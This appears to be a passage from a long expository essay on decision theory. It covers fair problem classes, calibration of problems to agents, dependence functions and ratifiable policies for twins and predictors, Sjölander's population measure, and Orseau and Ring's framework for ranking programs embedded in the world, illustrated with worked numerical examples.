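| World that pays 0 to one program and 1 to others | 0 | 1 | no |
| Agent simulates predictor | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | no |
| $100 unless the agent has ever used the theory | $0 | $0 | no |

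The last problem passes the test but doesn't fit the typed form, because two agents with the same policy and different pasts get different amounts. This exception matters little, because neither agent has anything to decide and one can write a separate constant function for each.

"Agent simulates predictor" fails the test, but the same row of the table shows that it is solvable. A program that takes one box quickly enough for the predictor to follow gets the million. One reader of Slepnev's version suggested the agent might prove that relying on any very long proof leads to only $1,000, and then rely on a shorter one. The reply was that the agent could find such a proof but couldn't act on it. The agent would succeed if it could ignore the result of its long calculation, but its decision rule didn't allow this.

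### Fair problems and how theories still fail them

In *Fair problem class*, Yudkowsky calls a class of problems fair if payoffs depend only on agents' choices and policies, and not directly on their algorithms. A problem that pays $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y is fair. A problem that pays $10 only to agents that choose X because it comes before Y in the alphabet is unfair, since an agent that chooses X to get the money receives nothing.

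Which problems count as fair depends on the theory. According to Yudkowsky's *Updateless decision theories*, the fair problems for a timeless theory that updates on its observations are those in which the payoff depends only on what the agent does given the observations it actually receives. For an updateless theory, the payoff may also depend on what the agent would do given any other observation. Counterfactual mugging is fair only for an updateless theory, because when the coin lands heads, what the agent is paid depends on how it would have answered a request it never receives.

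The updateless class is essentially the set of problems that the typed form can express, since the world function can run the policy on any information. It contains every problem in the timeless class, so an updateless theory has to handle more cases. "Agent simulates predictor" is in neither class.

Even a fair problem can be set up to defeat a particular theory. The post *Problematic Problems for TDT* prompted a general recipe for such problems, in which an agent may take one of ten boxes. The organiser has repeatedly simulated an agent that uses some theory, T, on this same problem, and has put a prize in the box that the simulated agent is least likely to take. Because that box is the least likely of ten, an agent using T wins at most a tenth of the time. An agent using another theory could work out where the prize is and win every time.

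This problem is fair by Yudkowsky's definition, because everyone who takes the same box gets the same amount. One can also write it as a world function that includes the code of T. But if the agent uses T, that code is a copy of the agent's own reasoning, which the typed form allows only if the copy runs the supplied policy. So whether this world function meets the restriction depends on the agent. The problem is also awkward for the rewriting test. An agent using T could do better by rewriting itself if it had time to work out what the simulated agent does, since the simulated agent had no such opportunity.

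In provability logic, a problem can be formally defined as fair if two agents that take the same action always get the same outcome. For each decision theory that fits the definitions, there is a provably fair problem in which the theory gets the second-best outcome and a simple rival gets the best. In that problem, any action other than the one the theory would take leads to a better outcome. One commenter called this a computational trick, because the rival has to compute for longer than the theory it beats, and the theory would do just as well if it were given the rival's result.

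A companion theorem supports the commenter. It shows that for every provably fair problem of this kind, there are true axioms that make a proof-searching version of updateless decision theory choose the best action. The simplest such axiom states which outcome each action leads to. The theory chooses correctly once it is given this dependence, so it failed because it couldn't derive the dependence from the problem's text. Even with the axiom, the theory won't choose the best action in every problem, because someone can write a new problem that defeats the strengthened version.

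### Agents that don't fit the problem

Demski's definition of a decision problem also lets us check whether the beliefs a problem gives an agent match what actually happens to the agent. If they do, Demski calls the problem "calibrated" for that agent.

The Smoking Lesion, in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, fails this check for a causal decision theorist. Suppose half the population has the lesion, and 90 per cent of carriers smoke but 10 per cent of other people do. Then 90 per cent of smokers have the lesion. A causal decision theorist smokes with or without it, so only half of the smokers who follow the theory have the lesion. An agent that knows it decides this way must either reject the statistics or conclude that they don't apply to it. Demski concludes that one can't consistently put the agent into the problem.

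The difficulty arises for any decision procedure, not just a causal theorist's. If a procedure receives the same beliefs and options from people with and without the lesion, it will treat them alike, and its choices won't be correlated with the lesion. An agent that always refrains has the lesion half the time too, although in the statistics only 10 per cent of refrainers have it. To restore the correlation, the lesion has to change what the procedure receives, for example by producing a craving. But then the agent can take the craving into account, which is what the tickle defence relies on.

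The problem is easy to solve in the typed form. The world function gives the agent the lesion half the time, runs the policy, and makes cancer depend on the lesion alone. Smoking is therefore the better policy for anyone who enjoys it. The statistics about other smokers don't appear in the function. However, the typed form can't represent a lesion that changes the agent's decision rule, because the policy is an input and nothing in the world function can cause it. This omission matters for explaining why agents have the policies they do, but less for comparing policies.

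Demski finds Transparent Newcomb, in which both boxes are transparent, well defined because one can insert any procedure and calculate what happens. The problem looks equally inconsistent at first because, if the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing the large box empty, an agent that would then leave the small box never sees the large box empty. One commenter instead thought the Smoking Lesion seemed fairly well defined, because a person may have an urge to smoke and resist it, while a perfect predictor in Transparent Newcomb seemed to rule out some of the agent's supposed options.

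Demski makes calibration precise in two ways, which treat the predictor's simulations differently. Under "observation calibration", the agent's beliefs after an observation must match what happens when that observation really occurs. The predictor may also ask what the agent would do if it saw an empty box, even though it never will. Transparent Newcomb meets this condition, and the best policy is to leave the small box.

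Under "subjective-state calibration", beliefs must also be accurate when the predictor is only imagining the situation. An agent that is certain the box is empty would be wrong whenever its answer causes the predictor to fill it. To fix this, the author lets the agent know only that the box appears empty and that it may be inside a prediction. Suppose the agent cares about the money its real counterpart gets, and assigns probability q to being inside the prediction. Leaving the small box gains about $1,000,000 × q and loses $1,000 × (1 − q), so it is better if q is above roughly one in a thousand. An agent that updates on what it sees can therefore reach the updateless answer if it allows that it may be simulated.

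Demski prefers observation calibration, the looser condition, because it appears to cover more problems. One can reinterpret nearly every problem that meets the stricter condition as one that meets the looser condition, but doing the opposite seems to require limits on what powerful predictors may imagine. The stricter condition also requires a rule for counting real and simulated instances of the agent, and how to count them is disputed.

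Calibration gives a principled reason to dismiss some objections to a theory. If an agent using the theory could never be in the situation described, it makes no sense to object to what the agent would do there. Demski usually counts this in the theory's favour, but allows that a bad fit between problem and theory may sometimes reflect badly on the theory. He also acknowledges that real agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances, and that Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee that they become calibrated. An uncalibrated problem may therefore be a poor test of a theory but still describe a situation an agent could face.

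### Whether preferences decide what counts

Nesov objected to every restriction of this sort, arguing that an agent may ignore only what it doesn't care about. Since one usually can't specify in advance a class of facts that an agent is sure not to care about, Nesov concluded that decision theory "must not be typed".

The prime-number prize shows that preferences aren't quite the right criterion. An agent that wants money cares whether its code is prime, because a dollar depends on it. It can still ignore this fact when choosing, because the fact doesn't affect how its options compare. In "Agent simulates predictor", by contrast, the length of the agent's deliberation can cost it $999,000, so an agent that can control how long it deliberates has good reason to take this into account.

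On balance, this correction supports Nesov's conclusion. An agent can't tell whether a fact affects the comparison between its options unless it knows how the outcome depends on what it does, including how it deliberates. An agent that has to infer this dependence therefore can't begin by discarding everything except its policy. Someone testing decision theories, however, can reasonably leave out the prime-number prize, because the result wouldn't reflect how well anyone chose. Although "Agent simulates predictor" doesn't belong in a comparison of policies, it shouldn't be left out of the tests altogether, because its outcome can still be written as a function of the agent's program, and some programs do much better than others.

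## Which policy is best once the dependence is given

When the outcome depends only on the agent's policy and we are told how, we can calculate which policy is best. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) sets up a general form for such problems. CDT is causal decision theory, and anthropics is reasoning about who and where one is. The general form covers exact copies of the agent, as well as predictors and relatives who only resemble it.

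### Dependence functions and ex ante optimality

In this form, a decision problem is a process that moves from state to state until it stops. Its author specifies:

- the possible states, and how likely the process is to start in each
- the available actions, and how likely each action is to lead from one state to another
- the agent's utility for each state in which the process can end
- the "dependants", which are the parts of the world whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy, and which of them acts in each state
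- a dependence function F, which gives every dependant a policy for each policy the agent might have

The list represents the agent the same way it represents an exact copy, as a dependant whose policy always equals the agent's policy. The basic version leaves out observations, so a policy is a probability for each action. With two actions, a single number p describes the policy.

The ex ante expected utility of a policy is the average utility at the end of the process, given that the agent has this policy and the dependants have the policies F assigns them. The ex ante optimal policy is the one with the highest average.

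Take Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right three times in four. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability 0.25 + 0.5p. Therefore

EU(p) = 1,000,000 × (0.25 + 0.5p) + 1,000 × (1 − p) = 251,000 + 499,000p

One-boxing for certain is worth $750,000 and two-boxing for certain is worth $251,000. Calculating these values doesn't require knowing how the predictor works, only how often it fills the box for each policy, which F specifies.

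### Twins who reason almost alike

The dependence can be more complicated. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the police have caught Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora robbing a bank. Each can cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying against the other. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories, and she wakes twice to face the choice. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea's utilities are as follows.

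| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Defecting gains Dorothea 2 whatever Theodora does, and Theodora's cooperation is worth 3 to her. Suppose Dorothea cooperates with probability p, and Theodora cooperates with probability F(p) each time she wakes, independently of the other time. Then

EU(p) = 3F(p)² + 2 − 2p

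In one version of the problem, Theodora is the more indecisive twin. She acts much like Dorothea when p is near the middle, but still wavers when Dorothea is certain:

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

| p | F(p) | EU(p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.68 |
| 0.88 | 0.81 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 2.08 |

If Dorothea always defects, cooperating slightly more often makes her worse off, because F is almost flat near zero and Theodora hardly responds. In the middle F rises steeply, so cooperating more often makes Dorothea better off. Near 1 it flattens again, and the last increases in p make her worse off. The best policy is to cooperate about 88 per cent of the time. Always cooperating and always defecting are both worth 25/12.

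In another version, Dorothea takes a medicine while she decides. One time in five it confuses her and she chooses at random. If she would otherwise cooperate with probability p, she now cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She believes that Theodora will cooperate on both awakenings with this same probability, so F(p) is the square root of 0.8p + 0.1. The medicine affects Dorothea's own action too, which gives

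EU(p) = 3(0.8p + 0.1) + 2 − 2(0.8p + 0.1) = 2.1 + 0.8p

Dorothea should now always cooperate, which is worth 2.9, while always defecting is worth 2.1. If the confusion affected only Theodora's behaviour and not Dorothea's own, the figures would be 2.7 and 2.3. A causal decision theorist who treats Theodora's behaviour as fixed defects in both versions and gets about 2.1 each time.

### Before what?

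The best policy ex ante (beforehand) can depend on which earlier moment one has in mind. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem reads the agent's DNA at birth. An adult choosing a policy, and counting only what the commitment would cause, will commit to two-boxing, since this can't change what the predictor read. If the adult imagines choosing before birth, with the choice also shaping the DNA, one-boxing is better.

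Cooper and colleagues define ex ante expected utility evidentially, as the utility to expect given that the agent has a certain policy, so they don't have to pick a moment from which to evaluate it. This definition favours one-boxing no matter when the DNA test took place. They point out that a causal theorist would get the same figures by evaluating policies from a time early enough that all of the dependence is causal.

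The vantage point also determines what the agent knows. In counterfactual mugging, paying is the better policy for an agent that doesn't yet know how the coin landed, but not for one that knows it landed tails. The author picks one of these starting points by choosing the state in which the process starts, since F doesn't determine which to use.

One might also doubt that an agent should answer for a plan it had no chance to adopt. Meacham (2010) discusses a case of this kind without a predictor in *Binding and Its Consequences*. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many pieces. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9, though she could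 have had 0.999 by stopping after ten.

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who presented the case, think Eve's trouble comes from her inability to bind herself to a plan, not from her decision theory. Meacham argues against this excuse. It would also excuse causal decision theorists for leaving Newcomb's problem with $1,000, as long as they could have done better by binding themselves in time, which with the DNA predictor means before they were born.

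### How a causal theorist can reach the same policy

As with the transparent boxes, an agent facing the opaque box might suspect that it is the predictor's simulation, and that its choice therefore determines what goes into the box. If it thinks this is 50% likely, it expects one-boxing to bring $499,500 more than two-boxing, even by purely causal reasoning.

With a less reliable predictor, the agent has to decide how likely it is to be the simulation. Suppose the predictor that is right three times in four works by tossing a coin. On heads it fills the box with probability one half, and on tails it simulates the agent and acts on the result. There is always a real agent, and half the time there is also a simulated one.

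"Thirders" count the expected number of agents in each position, so they assign probability 1/3 to being simulated. "Halfers" think that facing the boxes is no evidence about the coin. They assign probability 1/2 to tails and divide it equally between the two agents, so they assign 1/4 to being simulated.

A thirder and a halfer would both take one box for the usual sums, but they disagree if the transparent box holds $400,000. One-boxing is still the better policy, worth $750,000 against $650,000 for two-boxing. For a thirder, the causal advantage of one-boxing is 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000, a gain of about $67,000. For a halfer, it is 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000, a loss of $50,000. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that thirding works in general if every dependant is an exact copy. Every ex ante optimal policy is then "ratifiable", meaning that an agent who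 expects to follow it can't expect to gain, causally, by departing from it on a single occasion.

Cooper and colleagues extend this result to dependants that aren't copies. The indecisive Theodora behaves as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time she woke, then did what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. Over two awakenings this makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. Thirding therefore gives Dorothea a probability of 6/7 of being simulated, and she reasons as follows:

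1. If she is simulated, her choice changes the majority only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p).
2. Changing the majority from defecting to cooperating raises the chance that Theodora cooperates on that awakening by 2/3.
3. This helps only if Theodora also cooperates on the other awakening, which has probability F(p). It is then worth 3.
4. If she is the real Dorothea, cooperating costs her 2.

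The expected advantage of cooperating on this one occasion is

(6/7) × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − (1/7) × 2

This is one seventh of the slope of EU(p). The slope is zero at the top of the curve, so if Dorothea expects to cooperate 88 per cent of the time, she has no reason to prefer either action. The optimal policy is therefore ratifiable.

No fixed number of simulations can reproduce the square root in the medication version, because combining the results of a fixed number of independent runs always gives a polynomial, and the square root isn't one. Cooper and colleagues give two ways around this. If F is continuous, one can approximate it as closely as one likes by using more simulations, and the optimal policies of the approximate problems approach those of the original. If F is also differentiable, meaning it has a well-defined slope everywhere, it is enough to match F near the policy the agent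 expects to follow.

They also give a rule that needs no simulations, called "generalised generalised thirding". It weights each dependant by how strongly its policy responds to the agent's. In the medication version, Dorothea can assign probability 1/6 to being herself and 5/6 to being Theodora on one of her awakenings. If she is Theodora, cooperating raises the chance of cooperation on both awakenings by 0.2, which is worth 0.6. If she is herself, she loses 2 by cooperating. Her expected gain from cooperating is 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, so she cooperates.

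Theodora needn't be simulating anyone for this to work. One defence of such beliefs is that an agent should identify with anything that behaves as it does, whatever it is made of. But Dorothea must know F, or at least its value and slope at her own policy, to form the right beliefs. A causal theorist who reasons this way therefore takes the dependence from the problem statement, just as someone who maximises EU(p) directly does.

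### Why worse policies can also be ratifiable

Ratifiability depends only on the slope of EU(p) at the policy the agent expects to follow, so the highest point on the curve is ratifiable, but so are other points where small changes don't help. With the indecisive twin, three policies are ratifiable: cooperating 88 per cent of the time, cooperating 36 per cent of the time, and never cooperating.

If Dorothea expects never to cooperate, she also expects the other two simulations to defect, so her choice can't change the majority. Cooperating would make her worse off only if she were the real Dorothea. Cooperating 36 per cent of the time is the worst policy, but the curve is flat there, as it is at the top. An agent who kept adjusting p in whichever direction looked better would leave this point after any small disturbance, and would end up at 88 per cent or at zero depending on which side it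 started. Certain cooperation isn't ratifiable, though it is worth exactly as much as certain defection.

When there are several observations, the test checks the choice at each one separately, holding the rest of the policy fixed. In the coin example that led Wei Dai to revise UDT1, always choosing $10 is ratifiable even though it is an inferior policy, because switching to $20 on heads alone pays nothing.

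An agent could instead compare whole policies, but this can take far more computation. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, study problems in which all the dependants are exact copies, or one agent that forgets what it has done. In one of their examples, an agent faces the same choice up to three times and never knows which time it is. It gets 10 for exiting on the third occasion, 1 for continuing all three times, and nothing for exiting earlier. If it continues with probability c, then

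EU(c) = 10c²(1 − c) + c³

The best value of c is 20/27, or about 0.74, which yields 1.83. Always continuing yields 1. Always exiting yields 0 but is ratifiable, since an agent that expects to exit at the next opportunity gains nothing by continuing once.

Every problem of this type amounts to maximizing a polynomial, and every polynomial of this kind corresponds to some such problem. Finding the maximum, even approximately, is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast on all large cases. Tewolde and colleagues generated 61 test problems, and a commercial solver that guarantees the best answer finished only on tiny ones. Ratifiable policies were much easier to find. The quickest methods were versions of "regret matching", which shifts probability towards actions that would have done better so far. They were often orders of magnitude faster than standard gradient methods, and their solutions were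 at least as good.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) also considers an evidential version of the test, in which an agent that changes its policy for one observation assumes that its copies with that observation change too. This version would rule out Dorothea's two bad policies, because her problem has only one observation, so the change covers her whole policy. But finding a policy that passes this version is also NP-hard, so an agent may be unable to find the best policy even though the given dependence determines which one it is.

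### When F jumps

If F isn't continuous, there may be no best policy. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the opaque box only if the agent's probability of one-boxing is above one half. An agent that takes one box 51 per cent of the time expects $1,000,490, and at 50.1 per cent it expects $1,000,499. It can always do slightly better by moving closer to one half, but at exactly one half the box is empty. If F is continuous, there is always a best policy, because a continuous function on a closed range has a highest value.

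Even when a best policy exists, causal reasoning may be unable to support it. Cooper and colleagues imagine a predictor that poisons a bottle of wine if there is any chance that the agent will drink it. Good wine is worth 1 to the agent, poisoned wine −100, and abstaining 0. An agent that drinks with probability p expects −100p, so it should never drink.

But suppose the agent expects to abstain, and therefore believes the wine is safe. If it is the real agent, it would enjoy the wine. If it is part of the predictor, its choice makes no difference, since nobody is going to drink. It has some reason to drink and none to abstain, so abstaining isn't ratifiable.

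Cooper and colleagues prove that no theory of self-locating belief can avoid this result if it meets two conditions. The theory must allow the agent some chance of being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and it must give zero probability to situations that can't arise under the agent's policy. An agent that broke the second condition could abstain for fear of poisoned wine, even though its own policy guarantees that the poisoned bottle will never exist.

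Their results also require the agent and its dependants to randomise independently. Suppose an agent may pay $1 for one of two boxes, and a predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box the simulation doesn't take. If the simulation takes neither, the predictor puts the $3 in a box at random. If the agent and the simulation randomise independently, the agent should choose a box by tossing a coin, which gains 50 cents on average. If the simulation's coin always lands the same way as the agent's, every box the agent buys is empty, and it should buy nothing. But a causal theorist who expects to buy nothing thinks each box has an even chance of holding the $3, and so buys one.

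### Choosing a decision theory for a whole population

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Arvid Sjölander asks which decision theory a legislator should promote through education or regulation. Sjölander evaluates each theory d by E(U(d)), the average utility people would have if an outside intervention made everyone follow d. This measure defines what it means for a theory to do well, which the usual arguments about Newcomb's problem leave undefined.

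Sjölander compares the standard theories with a new one, "personal decision theory". As Sjölander defines causal decision theory, it recommends the action with the best average effect across the population. Personal decision theory tells each agent to take the action that would be best for that agent:

a* = argmax E(U(a, ε) | ε; m)

Here ε stands for everything that distinguishes the agent from others, m is the agent's model of the world, and "argmax" gives the action a with the highest value. Suppose smoking is good for 60 per cent of people and bad for the rest, and each person gets 1 for the choice that suits them and 0 for the other. If everyone follows causal decision theory, everyone smokes and the average is 0.6, compared with 1 if everyone follows personal decision theory.

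Sjölander proves that no theory beats personal decision theory on this measure, given two assumptions:

- **Correct subjective models.** The model an agent uses to apply its theory is correct. For personal decision theory, this means that it gives the utility the agent would really get from each action.
- **No direct effect.** The theory an agent follows affects its utility only through the action it takes.

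If there is no direct effect, an agent's utility under any theory is U(a, ε), where a is the action the theory leads it to take. An agent that has a correct model and follows personal decision theory takes the action that maximizes this utility. No theory can do better for any one agent, so none can do better on average.

The assumption about correct models takes the dependence as already known. It requires the agent to know what it would get from every action, including the ones it won't take. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that is going to take the $5 would have to know what it would get by taking the $10. An agent that knows this for every action only has to pick the action with the highest payoff. The assumption of no direct effect limits which problems the theorem covers, but it doesn't give the agent any knowledge.

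Newcomb's problem violates the assumption of no direct effect, because the predictor may respond to signs of how the agent reasons, such as eye movements or neural activity. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing causal instead of evidential decision theory raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. Assuming that the evidential agents take one box, they do better if

Δ > 1,000 / 1,000,000

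so an effect of more than one in a thousand is enough. Personal decision theory recommends two-boxing and does as badly as causal decision theory, although its followers know exactly what each action would bring them. They know how their utility depends on the action, but here it also depends on what leads them to take that action.

Sjölander also considers theories that randomise. The chance that the predictor expects two-boxing is then a function q(p) of the agent's probability p of taking both boxes, so q is a dependence function under another name. For example, if the predictor simulates the agent twice and expects two-boxing only if both simulations take both boxes, then q(p) = p². The best policy is then to take both boxes with probability 1 in 2,000, which earns 25 cents more on average than always one-boxing.

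The measure can also differ from that of Cooper and colleagues in what it counts as dependence. If half the population takes one box and half takes both, and the predictor that reads DNA at birth is right about three quarters of each group, then half of all opaque boxes are full. Imposing a policy on adults wouldn't change their DNA, so it wouldn't change which boxes are full.

| Policy | Average for people who already have it | Average if someone imposed it on everyone |
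|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $750,000 | $500,000 |
| Take both boxes | $251,000 | $501,000 |

Cooper and colleagues' definition uses the figures for people who already have each policy and favours one-boxing, while Sjölander's uses the figures for an imposed policy and favours two-boxing. Both calculations are correct and start from the same facts about the predictor. The definitions differ in whether F describes how predictions vary between people with different policies, or how the prediction about a person would change if somebody changed that person's policy. Whoever writes F into the problem has to choose between these before anyone can calculate which policy is best.

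## Which program is best when the program is part of the world

Knowing the best policy isn't enough if the outcome also depends on how the agent computes its action, as in "Agent simulates predictor". *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) gives another example, the Heating Up game. An agent faces a box of prizes that normally gives each agent only one. The agent could crack the box and take ten, but only by first solving a puzzle that needs an enormous amount of computation. The box has a thermometer and destroys all its prizes if it detects too much heat from the agent.

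| Program | Action it computes | Prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one prize immediately | take one | 1 |
| Solves the puzzle by trying every answer, and overheats | crack the box | 0 |
| Has the puzzle's answer stored in its code | crack the box | 10 |

The last two programs have the same policy, but a programmer who knows how the prizes depend on the program can pick the best one. Orseau and Ring give a general definition of the best program for a world that itself runs the program. They call it "space-time embedded intelligence".

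### Moving the agent into the world

The definition builds on two earlier ones. Shane Legg's measure of intelligence averages an agent's reward over all computable environments. It ignores how much computation the agent needs, so the agent with the highest score, AIXI, would compute forever without acting. Under Stuart Russell's "bounded optimality", the best program is the one that does best among those that can run on a given machine. The machine runs the program for a short time at each step, perhaps a hundredth of a second, and takes a default action if the program hasn't produced one by then.

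In both definitions the agent does its computing outside the environment, where nothing can damage it. Orseau and Ring removed this separation in two stages. They first put the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each step the code proposes its next version, but the environment determines what that version will be. Such an agent can predict that people will update its code to give it new sensors, a prediction AIXI can't make even in principle. At this stage a separate device with unlimited computing power still runs the code.

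In the second stage, the environment runs the code too. The definition then needs no separate time limit, because the world determines how much computation the program gets. The best program is

π* = argmax V(π₁), over all programs π₁ of at most l bits

where

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

and the sum runs over every πₜ that might come next. The terms are:

- π₁, the initial program, which is whatever the programmer writes into some block of memory, and πₜ, what that memory holds at step t
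- ρ, the probability that the world produces πₜ, given what the memory has held so far
- u, the utility of the history up to step t, between 0 and 1
- γₜ, the weight on utility at step t, with all the weights adding up to a finite total
- l, the greatest number of bits the programmer is prepared to write

The value of a history is the expected utility of the next step plus the expected value of everything after it. Without the limit of l bits, the best initial program might be infinitely long. The limit applies only at the start, so the program may grow past l bits once the world is running. There are finitely many programs of at most l bits (more than 10³⁰¹ for l = 1,000), so at least one must have the highest value.

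V is an explicit dependence that takes a program as its argument, so it can also cover "Agent simulates predictor". The general approach is still in use in *The World Is Bigger!* (2025), which also models the environment as a computation that simulates the agent.

### A heart in the Game of Life

Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at once by a fixed rule. In the best-known one, the Game of Life, each cell is live or dead. A live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. Some patterns never change, and others travel across the grid, such as those called gliders.

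The programmer sets the cells in one square, and their pattern is the initial program. The cells outside the square may start in any state. One small pattern inside the square is the agent's "heart". Utility is 1 at each step when the heart is intact and 0 otherwise. If gliders from outside can destroy the heart, the best program is the arrangement of cells that keeps it intact for the longest expected time.

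Suppose that only two steps count, with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and that a broken heart never re-forms. A bare heart survives each step with probability 0.5, and a heart with a protective pattern around it survives with probability 0.9. Then

V(bare) = 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4

V(protected) = 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.864

The protected heart scores higher if the extra pattern fits in the square. If the protective pattern sometimes threw off debris that hit the heart, ρ would include this and the score would fall. The same calculation covers a program that spends too long computing its response to an approaching glider, because the glider keeps moving in the meantime. The formula therefore accounts for side effects, running time and destruction without special terms.

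The agent doesn't have to stay in its square. The heart might drift away, and the boundary between agent and environment might disappear soon after the start. Orseau and Ring note that πₜ can then be viewed as just the part of the world that the utility function depends on. That part could even be the whole grid, as when utility depends on the total number of live cells. Their framework leaves open what makes something the same agent over time, and therefore what it means for the agent to die.

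### What the ranking leaves out

The heart may need sophisticated protection that learns about its surroundings, or something simpler may be enough for it to survive. The Game of Life has small fixed patterns, called eaters, that absorb a glider and recover their shape. If gliders only came from one direction, a well-placed eater might be all the protection the heart needed. The definition ranks programs by what happens to them and doesn't require the best one to represent its utility function or consider alternatives.

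Orseau and Ring see this as an advantage. An agent that calculates the consequences of its own calculations has to reason about itself, but someone evaluating programs from outside doesn't have to solve that problem for them, because the best program will reason about itself only as far as this improves its results. Similarly, a programmer can compare a program that takes $5 with one that takes $10 without asking what either would have got if it had acted differently. Each program is evaluated in its own consistent world, much as in Jessica Taylor's proposal to let the source code vary with the policy.

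The drawback is that the programmer needs ρ. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", which they describe as the universe we live in. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the framework has no equation for calculating ρ, because it assumes nothing about what the agent observes. Soares objects that a programmer who can supply ρ has already described their beliefs about the world, so the framework explains little about how an agent inside a world should learn about it.

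Soares also wanted a way to score an agent in a world that doesn't mark where the agent is. This requires locating the agent and identifying what it "could have done". Orseau and Ring avoid both tasks by specifying a block of memory in advance and varying its contents. This works for a programmer with a computer in front of them, but an agent that finds itself in a world, like Emmy in Demski and Garrabrant's example, has no such block to vary.

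Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, think the framework seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. According to *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, the framework doesn't seem to have inspired any algorithms, and the best program probably depends on the details of the machine. A program that works on one computer may not run on another with a different operating system, and the best agent for the Game of Life probably looks nothing like the best agent for our universe. Evolutionary algorithms, which test many programs in a simulated world and vary the ones that do well, come closest to putting the idea into practice, but the simulation never quite matches the real world.

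Orseau answered such complaints in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He agreed that the framework is general enough to describe a stone, but replied that an AI spread over many computers and robots would be hard to identify as a single agent anyway. To those who found the framework too hard to use, he said "don't blame the framework, blame the real world". That is a fair defence of the framework as a description of the programmer's task, but it doesn't help a programmer who lacks ρ.

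### Where the choice lies

Orseau and Ring say that only the processes that define the initial program, such as the programmers, make real choices. After that, the agent's choices result from computations the environment performs on the program's bits. They add that the programmers are also part of the environment, so the agent ultimately comes from the environment's initial conditions.

The remark describes the formula accurately, since the maximum is over π₁ alone and every later program follows from ρ. But it is hard to defend as a claim about choice in general. If a program doesn't really choose because the world computes it, then a programmer doesn't either, because the world also computes the programmer's brain.

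The formula can also start at a later time. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) observe in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that it describes the goal of an AI choosing its next version. The AI is then the programmer, and π₁ is its successor.

Either way, someone inside the world has to evaluate programs that they won't write. In this framework, the program doesn't have to handle logical counterfactuals, but the programmer has the related problem of deciding what to assume about the rest of the world when supposing that the memory holds a certain program.

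### Conditioning on a program or placing it there

In *Intelligence metrics and decision theories*, Vanessa Kosoy showed that this supposition is ambiguous. She considered Orseau and Ring's framework too general without a constraint on ρ, so she started with a prior that gives higher probability to worlds with short descriptions. She then updated it as if the world had followed the programmer's working model for some period. The longer the period, the more weight the updated prior gives the model. She treated the choice of program as a decision, such as what to enter into a robot, and found that different decision theories give different measures of how good the program is.

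An invented example shows the difference. Rich worlds, worth 10, and poor worlds, worth 0, are equally likely. Program P is in 90 per cent of rich worlds and 10 per cent of poor ones, and program Q is in the rest. Running P reduces a world's value by 1.

The evidential measure is the expected utility given that the machine holds the program. The causal measure is the expected utility if a "divine intervention" wrote the program into the machine, regardless of what happened before.

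| | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 | 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 |
| Q | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

Conditioning favours P and intervening favours Q, although the programs and worlds are the same in both calculations. Orseau and Ring's formula doesn't specify which calculation to use. They allow ρ to be a mixture of possible environments, here the rich and the poor. If the mixture also covers how π₁ came about, conditioning on P raises the weight of the rich environments from 0.5 to 0.9. If π₁ is an input from outside, the weights stay at 0.5.

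Wyeth and Hutter found the evidential effect in an agent that models its own actions in the same way as its observations. When the agent acts, it gives more weight to worlds in which that action was more probable, so its actions change which world it thinks it is in. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) finds that evidential decision theory has two natural versions for an agent that acts repeatedly inside its environment, because the agent may update on its next action or on its entire policy, while causal decision theory has only one. In the example, suppose P and Q both begin by switching on a lamp. Switching on the lamp is then no evidence about whether the world is rich, but running P is.

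The right answer in the example depends on why P is more common in rich worlds. Here are two explanations that fit the same numbers:

- **Wealth comes first.** Programmers in rich worlds can afford expensive programs, so they usually install P. Installing P doesn't make anyone rich, and Q is the better choice.
- **A patron predicts the program.** Before the programmer decides, a patron predicts which program they will install, and is right nine times in ten. The patron makes the world rich if the prediction is P. Programmers who install P do much better, as one-boxers do in Newcomb's problem.

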